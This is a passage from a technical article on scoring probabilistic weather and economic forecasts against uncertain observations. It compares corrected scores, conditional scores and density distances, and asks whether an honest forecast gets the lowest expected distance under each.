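For a given truth, the middle term averages to zero and the last averages to ω². The squared error from the reading is therefore too large by ω² on average, and subtracting ω² gives the corrected score:

s(f, y) = log σ + [(y − μ)² − ω²]/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

If the truth has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the mean of the corrected score is

log σ + [(μ₀ − μ)² + σ₀²]/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π,

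which is also the mean score against the truth. The error variance has dropped out, so a change of instrument no longer changes the expected score.

The correction works for every true value separately, so the evaluator does not need to know which wind speeds are common. The errors need not be normal, as long as they average zero at every wind speed and the evaluator knows their variance. Apart from constants, the formula is half the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and variance. Ferro proposed corrected versions of that score for numerical quantities, so the evaluator can apply the method to an ensemble without smoothing it into a density.

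The method does not extend easily to the CRPS. For an ensemble, the CRPS as a function of the true value has a kink at every member. If the errors are normal, averaging any score over the possible readings gives a smooth function of the true value, so no score calculated from the reading can average exactly to the CRPS of an ensemble.

### Tornadoes and aircraft icing

For a yes-or-no event, the error is a wrong report. Let a be the probability of a report when the event happens, and b the probability of a report when it does not. The corrected Brier score of a forecast probability p needs one value for a report and another for no report, and the two must average to (1 − p)² when the event happens and to p² when it does not. Solving these two equations gives

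with a report: [(1 − b)(1 − p)² − (1 − a)p²]/(a − b),

with no report: [a p² − b(1 − p)²]/(a − b).

Suppose observers report 80 per cent of events and raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of other occasions. A forecast of 70 per cent then scores −0.024 if there is a report and 0.547 if there is none. When the event happens, the corrected score averages 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09, which is the ordinary Brier score. A single corrected score can be negative, unlike the ordinary score. The two report probabilities have to differ clearly, because the formulas divide by their difference, a − b.

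Ferro gives a general method for categories and illustrates it with forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing, two hazards whose observations depend on people. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, an earlier paper that considers the same two hazards, extends a test of whether forecasts have more skill than the climate average.

Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, estimated the error rates by comparing pilots' reports with measurements from specially equipped research aircraft, counting a report as icing if it described anything worse than a "trace". Since the pilots and research aircraft were not in the same place at the same time, the estimates depend on how one pairs the reports with the measurements. Pocernich tried several pairings and used the one with the most agreement, which probably makes pilots look more reliable than they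 are.

### Averaging over the possible truths

Ferro asks what the score should be for each possible truth. Philippe Naveau and Julie Bessac start from the reading and ask what the score against the truth would probably be. They proposed this in 2018 and developed it in Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*. Their conditional score is the average of the ordinary score over the posterior density of the truth:

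s(f, y) = E[s₀(f, X) | Y = y],

where s₀ is the ordinary score, X the truth and Y the reading. Since it averages a score over a density, the method is closer to the distances between densities than it first appears.

If the truth is normal with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the error is normal with variance ω², the posterior mean is

ȳ = (ω²μ₀ + σ₀²y)/(σ₀² + ω²),

and the posterior variance is v = ω²σ₀²/(σ₀² + ω²). The conditional logarithmic score is then

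log σ + [v + (ȳ − μ)²]/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

Ferro's formula subtracts the error variance from the squared error. This one first moves the reading towards the usual value, which makes the squared error smaller, and then adds the posterior variance. The table shows the scores of the forecast with mean 8 and variance 4 for three readings.

| Reading (m/s) | Ordinary score | Widened forecast | Ferro's score | Conditional score |
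|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.612 | 1.724 | 1.487 | 1.712 |
| 5 | 2.737 | 2.624 | 2.612 | 2.432 |
| 3 | 4.737 | 4.224 | 4.612 | 3.712 |
| Average over all readings | 2.237 | 2.224 | 2.112 | 2.112 |

The last two columns have the same average, but the conditional score varies less from day to day.

The lower variance follows from the law of total variance. The variance of any quantity equals the variance of its conditional average plus the average of its conditional variance, so the conditional average never varies more than the quantity itself. The conditional score is the average of the true score given the reading, so it varies no more than the true score. The true score is in turn the average of Ferro's score given the truth, so it varies no more than Ferro's score. In the wind example the variances are 0.32 for the conditional score, 0.50 for the true score and 0.78 for Ferro's score.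 An evaluator using Ferro's score would therefore need about 2.4 times as many independent days as one using the conditional score to estimate the forecast's mean score with the same precision. The argument also applies to the difference between two forecasts' scores, which decides a comparison.

The method works for the CRPS too, because averaging over the posterior needs no equation to be solved. With d = ȳ − μ and τ² = σ² + v, the conditional CRPS of a normal forecast is

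2τφ(d/τ) + d(2Φ(d/τ) − 1) − σ/√π.

For the reading of 5 m/s it is 1.575 m/s, compared with 1.989 m/s for the ordinary CRPS.

Adding a normal error to a small amount of rain can give a negative amount, so Bessac and Naveau multiply the true amount by a random error factor instead. They give the true amount a gamma distribution with shape α₀ and rate β₀, and the error factor an inverse gamma distribution with parameters a and b. For a reading y, the posterior distribution of the true amount is then a gamma distribution with shape α₀ + a and rate β₀ + b/y. In one of their examples, with α₀ = 7, β₀ = 2, a = 9 and b = 8, the true amount has a prior mean of 3.5, and its posterior mean after a reading of 10 is only 5.7. Under this model, the true amount and the reading are always above zero, so dry days, which caused the trouble in the Dutch rain forecasts, need a separate model.

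### A simulation and a month of wind in Wisconsin

Bessac and Naveau simulated true values with mean 0 and variance 4, and added errors with variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They tested whether a forecast was perfect by comparing its mean logarithmic score over 1,000 values with the expected score of a perfect forecast measured against the true values. They repeated the test 10,000 times for each of many forecasts with different means and spreads.

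The conditional score detected imperfect forecasts about as often as the score calculated from the true values. The ordinary score, calculated from the noisy readings, rejected even the perfect forecast too often, and did so more often as the errors grew. With an error variance of 1, the noise raises the perfect forecast's mean score by 0.125, which is more than four standard errors in a test with 1,000 readings.

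The simulation did not include Ferro's score. That score has the right mean, so it would not have this fault, but its larger variance would make small forecast errors harder to detect. The simulation computed the conditional score using the exact distribution of the truth and the exact error variance.

In the test on real data, Bessac and Naveau scored the distribution of a weather model's output against 744 hourly average wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin in January 2012. They took an error variance of 0.25 from Pinson and Hagedorn, and the distribution of the truth, with mean 2.55 and standard deviation 1.23, from a statistical model they had fitted to the region in earlier work. The conditional scores varied much less than the ordinary ones, and their means were closer to the ideal score.

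The lower variance was to be expected because, with these numbers, the posterior mean gives a weight of 86 per cent to the reading and 14 per cent to the usual wind. If the model is right, the variance of the logarithmic score falls by 26 to 46 per cent, depending on how far the forecast is off-centre.

The closer mean is weaker evidence because nobody observed the true wind. The ideal score came from the same fitted distribution that the conditional score uses as its prior, so correcting the readings towards that distribution should bring the score closer to the ideal. The calculation also appears to apply an error variance for speeds in metres per second, without conversion, to a model fitted to transformed speeds, which were closer to a normal distribution.

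### What the corrections require

All these methods require an estimate of the size of the error, which can be poor. Ben Bouallègue found that the wind model understated the difference between stations and grid squares in winter and overstated it in summer. Supporters of corrected scores can reply that constructing an observed density requires the same information, and that ignoring the error amounts to assuming it is zero.

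A wrong error variance harms Ferro's score the most. A forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the true variance plus the actual error variance minus the assumed one. If the evaluator of the wind forecasts assumes 1.5 instead of 1, the best variance to announce is 3.5 instead of 4, a modest distortion. But if a forecaster can predict the wind with a variance of 0.25 and the evaluator assumes an error variance of 1.3 when it is really 1, the corrected squared error averages 1.25 − 1.3 = −0.05. Dividing this negative number by an ever smaller forecast variance lowers the score without limit, so the forecaster does best by claiming near certainty. The widened score would also reward a claim of certainty in this case, but only by a small, finite amount.

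Ferro's score is also erratic for sharp forecasts, even when the error variance is right. For the same forecaster, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and an error variance of 1, it is −1.77 when the reading equals the forecast mean and 6.23 when the reading is 2 m/s away. Its standard deviation is five times that of the score against the truth, so the evaluator needs 25 times as many days for the same precision. The widened score is −log of an ordinary density and varies much less, from 1.03 to 2.63 for the same two readings. It is therefore better for ranking sharp forecasts at one station, while Ferro's score is better for tracking one centre's performance through changes of instrument, if the record is long.

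The conditional score avoids extreme values but needs a prior distribution for the truth. Suppose the evaluator of the wind forecasts believes the usual wind is 10 m/s when it is really 8 m/s. The posterior means then average 8.4 m/s, and a forecast centred on 8.5 m/s scores better than the correct one.

Even a correct prior can mislead when the forecast changes from day to day. The conditional score and the score against the truth have equal means for one fixed forecast, but a daily forecast contains information about that day's truth that a long-run distribution lacks. Suppose a skilful forecaster predicts each day's wind with a variance of 1, so the daily forecast means have a variance of 3 around the usual 8 m/s. Another forecaster always forecasts the long-run distribution, with variance 4. Against the truth, the skilful forecaster's mean logarithmic score is 1.419 and the other's is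 2.112. The conditional score, with the long-run distribution as prior and an error variance of 1, gives 2.019 and 2.112, so most of the skilful forecaster's advantage disappears. With an error variance of 2, the skilful forecaster scores worse than the other, at 2.419 against 2.112. This happens because the prior pulls each reading back towards 8 m/s and away from the skilful forecaster's prediction. Ferro's score gives 1.419 and 2.112 in both cases.

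An evaluator could use a prior that changes daily, but it would have to come from a forecast, and the score would then favour forecasters who agree with that forecast.

Corrections can also fail because the errors depend on the forecast. Many centres verify against their own analyses, which start from a recent model forecast. Saetra and colleagues found that no analysis falls outside the ensemble at the start of a forecast, because the members are arranged symmetrically around the analysis. Their results suggest that this effect lasts about a day. When the errors depend on the forecast, the middle term in Ferro's derivation no longer averages to zero. If the analysis errs in the same direction as the forecast, the corrected score is too favourable to the centre's own model.

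### Large errors of unknown size

Sometimes the evaluator has no reliable estimate of the error and can only choose a score that is less sensitive to it. Kleen (2024), in *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts*, shows that gross measurement errors affect rankings less under the CRPS than under the logarithmic score.

This happens because the logarithmic score of a normal forecast grows with the square of the distance between forecast and reading, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. Suppose the true wind has mean 8 m/s and standard deviation 2. One forecaster announces exactly this distribution, and another announces a standard deviation of 3. After 99 days with accurate readings, the correct forecast should lead by about 12.6 under the logarithmic score and 5.5 m/s under the CRPS. On the hundredth day, someone types 28 m/s instead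 of 8. The wide forecast gains 27.4 under the logarithmic score and wins overall, but gains only 0.56 m/s under the CRPS and still loses.

Economists often face this problem because statistical offices revise their figures. Kleen tested the result in simulations modelled on US growth figures and financial market volatility, and in forecasts of the variance of share prices for companies in the S&P 100 index. However, the CRPS does not correct for small, regular errors. With a known error variance of 1, the forecast with variance 5 still has the lowest expected CRPS against readings, so the evaluator has to correct for the error.

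## How each distance ranks forecasts that are shifted, too wide or too narrow

A forecast density can be centred in the wrong place, too wide or too narrow. This section compares these errors using an observed density that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and three forecasts with one error each. Forecast A has the right spread but is centred on 1. Forecasts B and C have the right centre, but their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. These are not the wind forecasts A, B and C used earlier.

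| Distance from the observed density | A: shifted | B: too wide | C: too narrow | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (nats) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.81 | B, A, C |
| Hellinger | 0.343 | 0.325 | 0.325 | B and C level, A |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | C, A and B level |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | C, B, A |
| Integrated quadratic | 0.271 | 0.092 | 0.046 | C, B, A |

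The overconfident forecast C comes last under the Kullback-Leibler divergence and first under the Wasserstein and integrated quadratic distances.

Forecast A's place in these rankings depends on the size of its shift, and a shift of 1 is arbitrary. It would be fairer to find the shift at which a forecast with the right spread scores as badly as B or C.

| Distance | Shift as bad as B | Shift as bad as C |
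|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Hellinger | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Integrated quadratic | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, halving the forecast's spread is as bad as shifting its centre by 1.27 standard deviations, but under the integrated quadratic distance it is only as bad as a shift of 0.40 standard deviations.

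### Where the orders come from

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise from relying on a forecast instead of the observed density. If the true value is x, the extra surprise for forecast C is 1.5x² − 0.69 nats. Near the centre this is negative, but never below −0.69 nats, because C's density at the centre is twice the observed one. Away from the centre it grows with the square of x and has no limit. For forecast B the extra surprise is 0.69 − 0.375x², which never exceeds 0.69 nats. The average of x² is 1, so the divergence is 0.81 nats for C and 0.32 nats for B.

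For the other four distances, a change of units lets us compare B with C. B has a standard deviation of 2 and the observed density has one of 1. Dividing every value by 2 makes these 1 and 0.5, which gives the observed density and forecast C with their roles exchanged. A symmetric distance does not depend on the roles, so B's distance equals C's multiplied by the factor by which the distance changes when every value is doubled. The Hellinger distance does not change, so B and C tie. The Wasserstein and integrated quadratic distances double, so B's distance is exactly twice C's. The argument fails for the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it is not symmetric.

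The integrated quadratic distance also puts the shifted forecast, A, much further behind B and C than the order-1 Wasserstein distance does, because it squares the gaps between the forecast and observed distribution functions. The largest gap is 0.38 for A and 0.16 for both B and C, a ratio of 2.4 that becomes 5.6 when squared.

If forecast C is narrowed until it gives the value 0 with certainty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite and the Hellinger distance reaches its maximum of 1. But the order-1 Wasserstein distance rises only to 0.80, the same as for forecast B, and the integrated quadratic distance only to 0.234. Both of these distances therefore rank a forecast with no uncertainty above forecast A, which has the correct spread but is one standard deviation off-centre.

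### The 2025 results on asymmetric penalties

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, generalize the change-of-units argument to a theorem about proper scores. They compare a forecast that stretches the true distribution by some factor with one that shrinks it by the same factor. For any distribution, the CRPS gives the shrunken forecast the lower expected score. The quadratic score, whose divergence is the squared difference between the densities, gives the stretched forecast the lower one, and the spherical score gives both the same.

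With the logarithmic score, the ranking of the stretched and shrunken forecasts depends on the distribution. The stretched forecast scores better for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions, the shrunken one scores better for the inverse gamma, and the two tie for the Cauchy. The common statement that the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence most heavily is therefore true for most familiar distributions, but not all.

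All the scores studied treat upward and downward shifts of the same size alike, with two exceptions. The behaviour of the weighted CRPS depends on its weight, and the logarithmic score can separate the two shifts when the distribution is skewed. For example, forecasts of Covid-19 deaths have a long upper tail, and their logarithmic score was better when they were shifted down than when they were shifted up.

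These results depend on treating twice the spread and half the spread as equal errors. If errors are instead equal when the standard deviation is off by the same amount, the counterpart of forecast C has a standard deviation of 1.5. Its integrated quadratic distance is 0.028, against 0.046 for C, so the wide forecast now ranks better. The two Wasserstein distances rank the two forecasts equally. Ratios are the more natural way to compare spreads, because spread cannot fall below zero, but the claim that the CRPS gives narrow forecasts better scores depends on comparing errors as ratios.

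Buchweitz and colleagues show that, for a quantity that is always positive, weighting each threshold t in the CRPS by 1/t makes the penalties for stretching and shrinking equal, but makes those for upward and downward shifts unequal. They prove that no weight function, apart from one that is zero everywhere, balances both pairs of penalties.

Their test on climate models compares two densities, as scoring a forecast against an uncertain observation does. They compared monthly maximum summer temperatures from 30 CMIP6 models with observations at 3,055 grid points for 1950 to 2014, after removing each model's error in the mean. Replacing spreads that were too wide with ones too narrow by the same factor improved the integrated quadratic distance for all 30 models. Replacing spreads that were too narrow with ones too wide by the same factor improved the Kullback-Leibler divergence for all 30.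 An evaluator could therefore make every model look better without making any more accurate.

The asymmetry also appears in rankings of forecasters. In the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, teams predicted weekly deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading teams by both scores. On average, the four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. One team fell from fourth under the logarithmic score to eighth under the CRPS, while another rose from sixth to second. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern among 50 leading entries in the M5 retail sales competition. In both cases, the choice of score moved teams in the direction the theorem predicts, but the rankings don't show whether the narrow forecasts were too narrow.

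The asymmetry also affects a forecaster who is unsure of the spread but has to issue a single normal distribution. Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5. The best normal forecast then has a standard deviation of 1.46 under the logarithmic score and 1.15 under the CRPS, both above the geometric mean of 1. Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging. Both scores are still proper, because the mixture of the two normal distributions, which is what the forecaster believes, has the lowest expected score.

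### Whether near misses deserve credit

The different rankings reflect an older dispute about which parts of a forecast should affect its score. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo argued that when judging a scientist's conclusions we should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value" (quoted in Ehm and Gneiting, 2011, *Local proper scoring rules of order two*). On this view, the probability given to outcomes that did not happen is irrelevant. The logarithmic score is the only smooth proper score for a continuous quantity that depends only on the density at the outcome.

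Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes the most detailed recent case for this side. Du points out that the CRPS of a given forecast is lowest when the outcome falls on the forecast's median, even if the forecast gives the median no probability. In a simplified version of Du's example, one forecaster says the wind speed will be within 0.25 m/s of either 4 or 6 m/s, with equal probability, and a second says the same of 5 and 7 m/s. The wind speed turns out to be exactly 5 m/s. The first forecaster, who ruled out 5 m/s, gets a CRPS of 0.458 m/s. The second, who gave half the probability to speeds within 0.25 m/s of the outcome, gets 0.521 m/s, which is worse. Du concludes that the CRPS does not reliably reward probability placed near the outcome, which is the usual reason for choosing it.

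The example is correct but not conclusive. The losing forecast had the other half of its probability 2 m/s away, while the winning forecast had all of its probability within 1.25 m/s of the outcome. Someone whose losses grow with the size of the error could reasonably prefer the winning forecast. The example also shows that "credit for near misses" is a loose description of the CRPS. The score depends on how far all the forecast probability lies from the outcome, so a large share far from the outcome can outweigh a share close to it.

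Du also objects that a difference in CRPS has no direct interpretation, unlike a difference in logarithmic scores, and that the CRPS can rank two forecasts differently when wind speed is cubed to give power. In Du's comparison of two wind forecasts, the ranking changes if the wind speed is between about 11.5 and 11.9.

One argument against the logarithmic score is that it harshly penalizes a single badly missed observation. According to *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), some researchers see it as an advantage that the CRPS is less sensitive to outliers and gives credit for probability near the outcome. Buchweitz and colleagues add that scores derived from real decisions are often not local, because the loss from a decision usually depends on how wrong the forecast was.

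Ehm and Gneiting find locality and sensitivity to distance both appealing but apparently incompatible, with neither clearly better, and report that the choice rarely matters in practice. On 23,691 temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, five proper scores all ranked the same statistical method slightly ahead of its rival. This is weak evidence about the choice, because none of the five scores was sensitive to distance. The quadratic and spherical scores are not local, but they use only the height of the density and ignore how far the forecast probability lies from the outcome.

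Someone who wants to discourage overconfidence does not have to accept Bernardo's principle. The quadratic score is not local, yet it gives B 0.066, A 0.125 and C 0.133, which is the same order as under the logarithmic score.

A score can be sensitive to distance without being lenient towards overconfidence. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which Juutilainen and colleagues proposed in 2012. At each threshold, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the side on which the outcome fell, and it adds these penalties over all thresholds. Its divergence is 0.92 for the shifted forecast A, 0.51 for the wide forecast B and 0.65 for the narrow forecast C. It ranks the shifted forecast last, as the integrated quadratic distance does, and the narrow forecast behind the wide one, as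 the Kullback-Leibler divergence does.

Bernardo's principle is weaker when the observation is uncertain, because the true value is unknown. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages over all the values that may have occurred. If the reading is 6 m/s with an error of 1 m/s, a forecast concentrated around 7 m/s gets much more credit than one concentrated around 12 m/s, because 7 m/s may well be the true speed. This credit for being close extends about as far as the measurement error. With a precise instrument it almost vanishes, and the disagreement over whether near misses deserve credit remains.

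Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, note that authors have argued for both properties and call the choice "ultimately subjective". That is fair when nobody knows what the forecast is for. When we know who will use it and what losses they face, we can use those losses to choose between the rankings.

### Which decisions favour which order

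The logarithmic score tracks a gambler's losses. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from forecast C, which has the better CRPS, and a gambler divides the stake according to forecast B. C's Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.49 nats higher than B's, so the gambler's money typically grows by a factor of about 1.63 in each round. Du points out that, in general, a bookmaker who chooses forecasts by a non-local score can expect to lose to a gambler who chooses them by the logarithmic score. Few forecast users bet this way, but the logarithmic score's ranking also suits anyone whose losses multiply and who cannot recover from ruin, such as an investor who reinvests everything.

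Most planners, such as a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare or a shop ordering stock, instead pick one number and pay for each unit of shortage or excess. If a unit of shortage costs 19 times as much as a unit of excess, the best plan is the 95th percentile of the distribution. The table shows the extra expected cost of planning with each forecast instead of the observed density, scaled so that one unit of shortage and one unit of excess together cost 1.

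| Percentile the planner needs | A: shifted up | B: too wide | C: too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.184 | 0 | 0 |
| 95th | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.054 |
| 99th | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.045 |

For the planner who needs the median, a wrong spread adds no cost, so only the shift matters. At the 95th percentile the narrow forecast still costs slightly less than the wide one, and it costs much more only at more extreme percentiles. Doubling these extra costs and averaging them over all percentiles gives the integrated quadratic distance. Its ranking therefore suits a weather service with many unknown users whose cost ratios are spread evenly. It is a poor guide for a dam operator who needs the 99th percentile, because percentiles that extreme have very little weight in the average.

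*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* likewise warns that weighting all quantiles equally is limiting when risk is asymmetric. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) therefore scores the 95th percentile separately, as a threshold for preparing reception capacity, and adds up the planner's costs over a range of high percentiles. Scores at high percentiles also depend on the direction of the error. All five distances give forecast A the same value as a forecast shifted down by 1, but for a planner who needs the 99th percentile, the downward shift gives a loss of 0.030, more than four times the loss for forecast A.

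The order-1 Wasserstein distance suits someone who uses the forecast to budget. If a cost changes by at most one euro for each unit of the outcome, the forecast's expected cost differs from the correct one by at most the order-1 distance in euros. When the cost is one euro per unit of the outcome, forecast A makes the budget wrong by the full distance, 1, while B and C give the right budget despite their wrong spreads. When the cost is one euro per unit of departure from 0 in either direction, as it might be for balancing an electricity grid, B overstates the budget by 0.80 and C understates it by 0.40. Which of these errors is worse depends on whether the user can borrow to cover a shortfall.

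## Whether an honest forecast gets the lowest expected distance

A forecaster has to issue the forecast density before anyone knows the observed density, but if they know which distance the evaluator will use, they can work out which forecast has the lowest expected distance. An honest forecast, meaning the distribution the forecaster believes, has the lowest expected distance under the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the integrated quadratic distance, but a different forecast can do better under the Hellinger and Wasserstein distances.

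### Propriety for a sample of outcomes

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues define the test for an evaluator who collects k outcomes and compares the forecast with gₖ, the distribution that gives each of those outcomes a probability of 1/k. If the outcomes come from g, a distance d is k-proper when

E d(g, gₖ) ≤ E d(f, gₖ)

for all distributions f and g, where E is the average over all the samples that g could produce. The distance is asymptotically proper if the inequality holds in the limit as k grows.

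Every score divergence is k-proper for every k, and the proof is short. By definition,

d(f, gₖ) = s(f, gₖ) − s(gₖ, gₖ).

The first term is the average score of f over the k outcomes. Each outcome comes from g, so the expected value of this average is s(f, g), whatever k is. The second term is the entropy of the sample and does not contain f. Subtracting the honest forecaster's expected distance therefore leaves

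E d(f, gₖ) − E d(g, gₖ) = s(f, g) − s(g, g) = d(f, g) ≥ 0.

The expected penalty for announcing f while believing g is thus d(f, g), regardless of the number of outcomes. The proof does not require independent outcomes, so it covers consecutive days with similar weather. It does require the sample to have finite entropy, so an evaluator using the Kullback-Leibler divergence must first sort continuous outcomes into categories.

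### A point forecast beats the truth under the Wasserstein distance

Suppose an evaluator will observe one outcome y, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The order-1 Wasserstein distance from a forecast to y is E|x − y|, the average distance between y and a value x drawn from the forecast. Forecasting the true uniform distribution gives an expected distance of 1/3, while forecasting that the outcome will be exactly 1/2 gives only 1/4.

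The CRPS, which is the integrated quadratic distance from a single outcome, subtracts half the average absolute difference between two draws from the forecast. This term is 1/6 for the uniform forecast and zero for the point forecast, so their expected scores are 1/6 and 1/4, and the honest uniform forecast has the lower one. The Wasserstein distance has no such term, so it does not reward forecasters for stating their uncertainty. With a single outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected order-1 distance always puts all its probability on the median of the outcome's distribution.

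Larger samples weaken the effect but do not remove it. At any threshold, the distribution function of the sample is the fraction of the k outcomes at or below that threshold. The expected absolute gap between the forecast and sample distribution functions is smallest when the forecast function equals the median of this fraction, which is a multiple of 1/k at almost every threshold. The best forecast is therefore a list of k equally likely values, even when the forecaster believes the outcomes follow a smooth density. With two outcomes from the uniform distribution, the best list is 0.293 and 0.707, with an expected distance of 0.195 against 0.229 for the uniform distribution itself. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tried k evenly spaced values in simulations and found that they scored better than the true distribution for every k up to 25. They conclude that the distance encourages climate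 modellers to produce too little spread.

Other distances can reward exaggerating the spread instead. Under the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two distribution functions, a forecaster who believes the observation is uniformly distributed on [0, 1] expects a distance of 3/4 from an honest forecast and 1/2 from one that puts half the probability at 0 and half at 1. Dividing the squared error in the mean by the forecast variance also rewards exaggerated spread, because a larger variance lowers the penalty.

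### The Hellinger distance rewards overstated confidence

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 25 per cent, and the evaluator will compare the forecast with one day, wet or dry. If the forecaster announces a probability f, the expected Hellinger distance is

0.25 √(1 − √f) + 0.75 √(1 − √(1 − f)).

When the chance of a wet day is 25 per cent, the honest forecast has an expected distance of 0.451, and a forecast of 10 per cent has one of 0.377. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues use this example to show that the distance is not k-proper. A forecast of zero has an even lower expected distance, 0.25, because its distance is 0 on a dry day and 1 on a wet day.

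They also report that a forecast of 10 per cent scored better than the honest forecast of 25 per cent in simulations with samples of 2, 5, 6 and 10 days. Exact calculation confirms this for 2 days, where the expected distances are 0.301 and 0.319, but not for the larger samples. With 10 days, the expected distance is 0.151 for the 10 per cent forecast and 0.102 for the honest one. The distance is still not 10-proper, because a forecast of 20 per cent does slightly better than the honest one.

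Squaring the distance makes the best forecast easy to derive. The expected squared distance is

1 − 0.25√f − 0.75√(1 − f),

which is smallest when √f and √(1 − f) are in the ratio 0.25 to 0.75. The forecast probabilities are then in the ratio 0.0625 to 0.5625, or 1 to 9, so the best forecast is exactly 10 per cent. *Hellinger-Kantorovich barycenter between Dirac measures* (2022) proves the general rule for single outcomes: the best forecast gives each value the square of its probability, before rescaling to a total of 1. Squaring hurts rare events most. A forecaster who believes in a 1 per cent chance of a flood does best by announcing about 0.01 per cent.

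The table shows the best forecast for someone who believes in a 25 per cent chance of rain.

| Days in the sample | Wasserstein, order 1 | Hellinger | Squared Hellinger | Any strictly proper score's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 25% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 23.0% | 25% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 24.9% | 25% |

The Hellinger distance is an f-divergence, a distance that averages some function of the ratio between two densities. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Replacing the Hellinger distance with total variation, another f-divergence, would therefore not ensure that an honest forecast gets the lowest expected distance.

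### When the observed density varies from case to case

The forecaster cannot know the observed density g in advance. It may be a sample of outcomes or, when observations are uncertain, a smooth density centred in a different place each day. The forecaster has beliefs about which g will occur, and the best forecast is the density f with the lowest expected distance from g under those beliefs.

For score divergences the earlier proof carries over. The expected score s(f, g) is an average over g, so averaging it again over the possible observed densities gives s(f, ḡ), where ḡ is their mixture. It follows that

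E d(f, g) = d(f, ḡ) + E d(ḡ, g).

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f equals ḡ. The mixture is therefore the best forecast under both the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the integrated quadratic distance. *Proper Scoring and Sufficiency* (2015) gives the same identity for Bregman divergences, the class that contains the score divergences. Frigyik, Srivastava and Gupta prove in *Functional Bregman Divergence and Bayesian Estimation of Distributions* that the expected Bregman divergence from a random density is lowest at its average.

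The squared Hellinger distance is one minus the overlap, so its expected value is

E H² = 1 − ∫ √f(x) · E√g(x) dx.

The integral is largest when √f is proportional to the average of √g. The best forecast is therefore the square of that average, rescaled to a total probability of 1. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) and *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020) both derive a family of averages that includes this one.

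The forecaster can minimise the expected squared order-2 Wasserstein distance separately at each quantile level u. The expected squared difference between F⁻¹(u) and G⁻¹(u) is smallest when F⁻¹(u) is the average of G⁻¹(u), so the best forecast is the distribution with the average quantile function, called the Wasserstein barycentre.

Suppose the observed density will be normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of either −2 or 2, with equal probability.

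- The mixture has one hump at −2 and another at 2.
- The average quantile function belongs to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, since averaging the quantiles of normal distributions averages their means and standard deviations, as *Risk Measures Estimation Under Wasserstein Barycenter* (2020) notes.
- The Hellinger answer keeps 44 per cent of the probability in each of the two original normals and puts the remaining 12 per cent in a third, centred on 0. This partly fills the valley between the humps and raises the density at 0 from 0.054 to 0.095.

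The table gives the expected distance of each forecast, with the lowest value in each column in bold.

| Forecast | Kullback-Leibler (nats) | Integrated quadratic | Squared Hellinger | Squared Wasserstein, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | **0.633** | **0.718** | 0.250 | 5.65 |
| Hellinger answer | 0.648 | 0.722 | **0.247** | 5.34 |
| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 1 | 2.000 | 0.972 | 0.393 | **4.00** |

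The forecast that minimises the expected Hellinger distance differs little from the mixture, and a forecaster gains almost nothing by announcing it instead. The forecast that minimises the expected Wasserstein distance describes what will happen much less well. It gives a 68 per cent probability to values between −1 and 1, where the truth falls only 16 per cent of the time. It still scores best because the penalty grows with the square of the distance moved, so moving all the probability 2 units every time is penalised less than moving half of it much further.

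With the order-1 Wasserstein distance, the mixture, the normal centred on 0 and either of the two original normals all have an expected distance of 2. The best forecasts under this distance are medians instead of averages, and *Wasserstein medians* (2023) studies ways to choose among them when there are several. If the chances are 60 to 40 instead of equal, the best forecast is the more likely of the two normals alone, with an expected distance of 1.6 against 1.92 for the mixture.

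### Posterior densities and small samples

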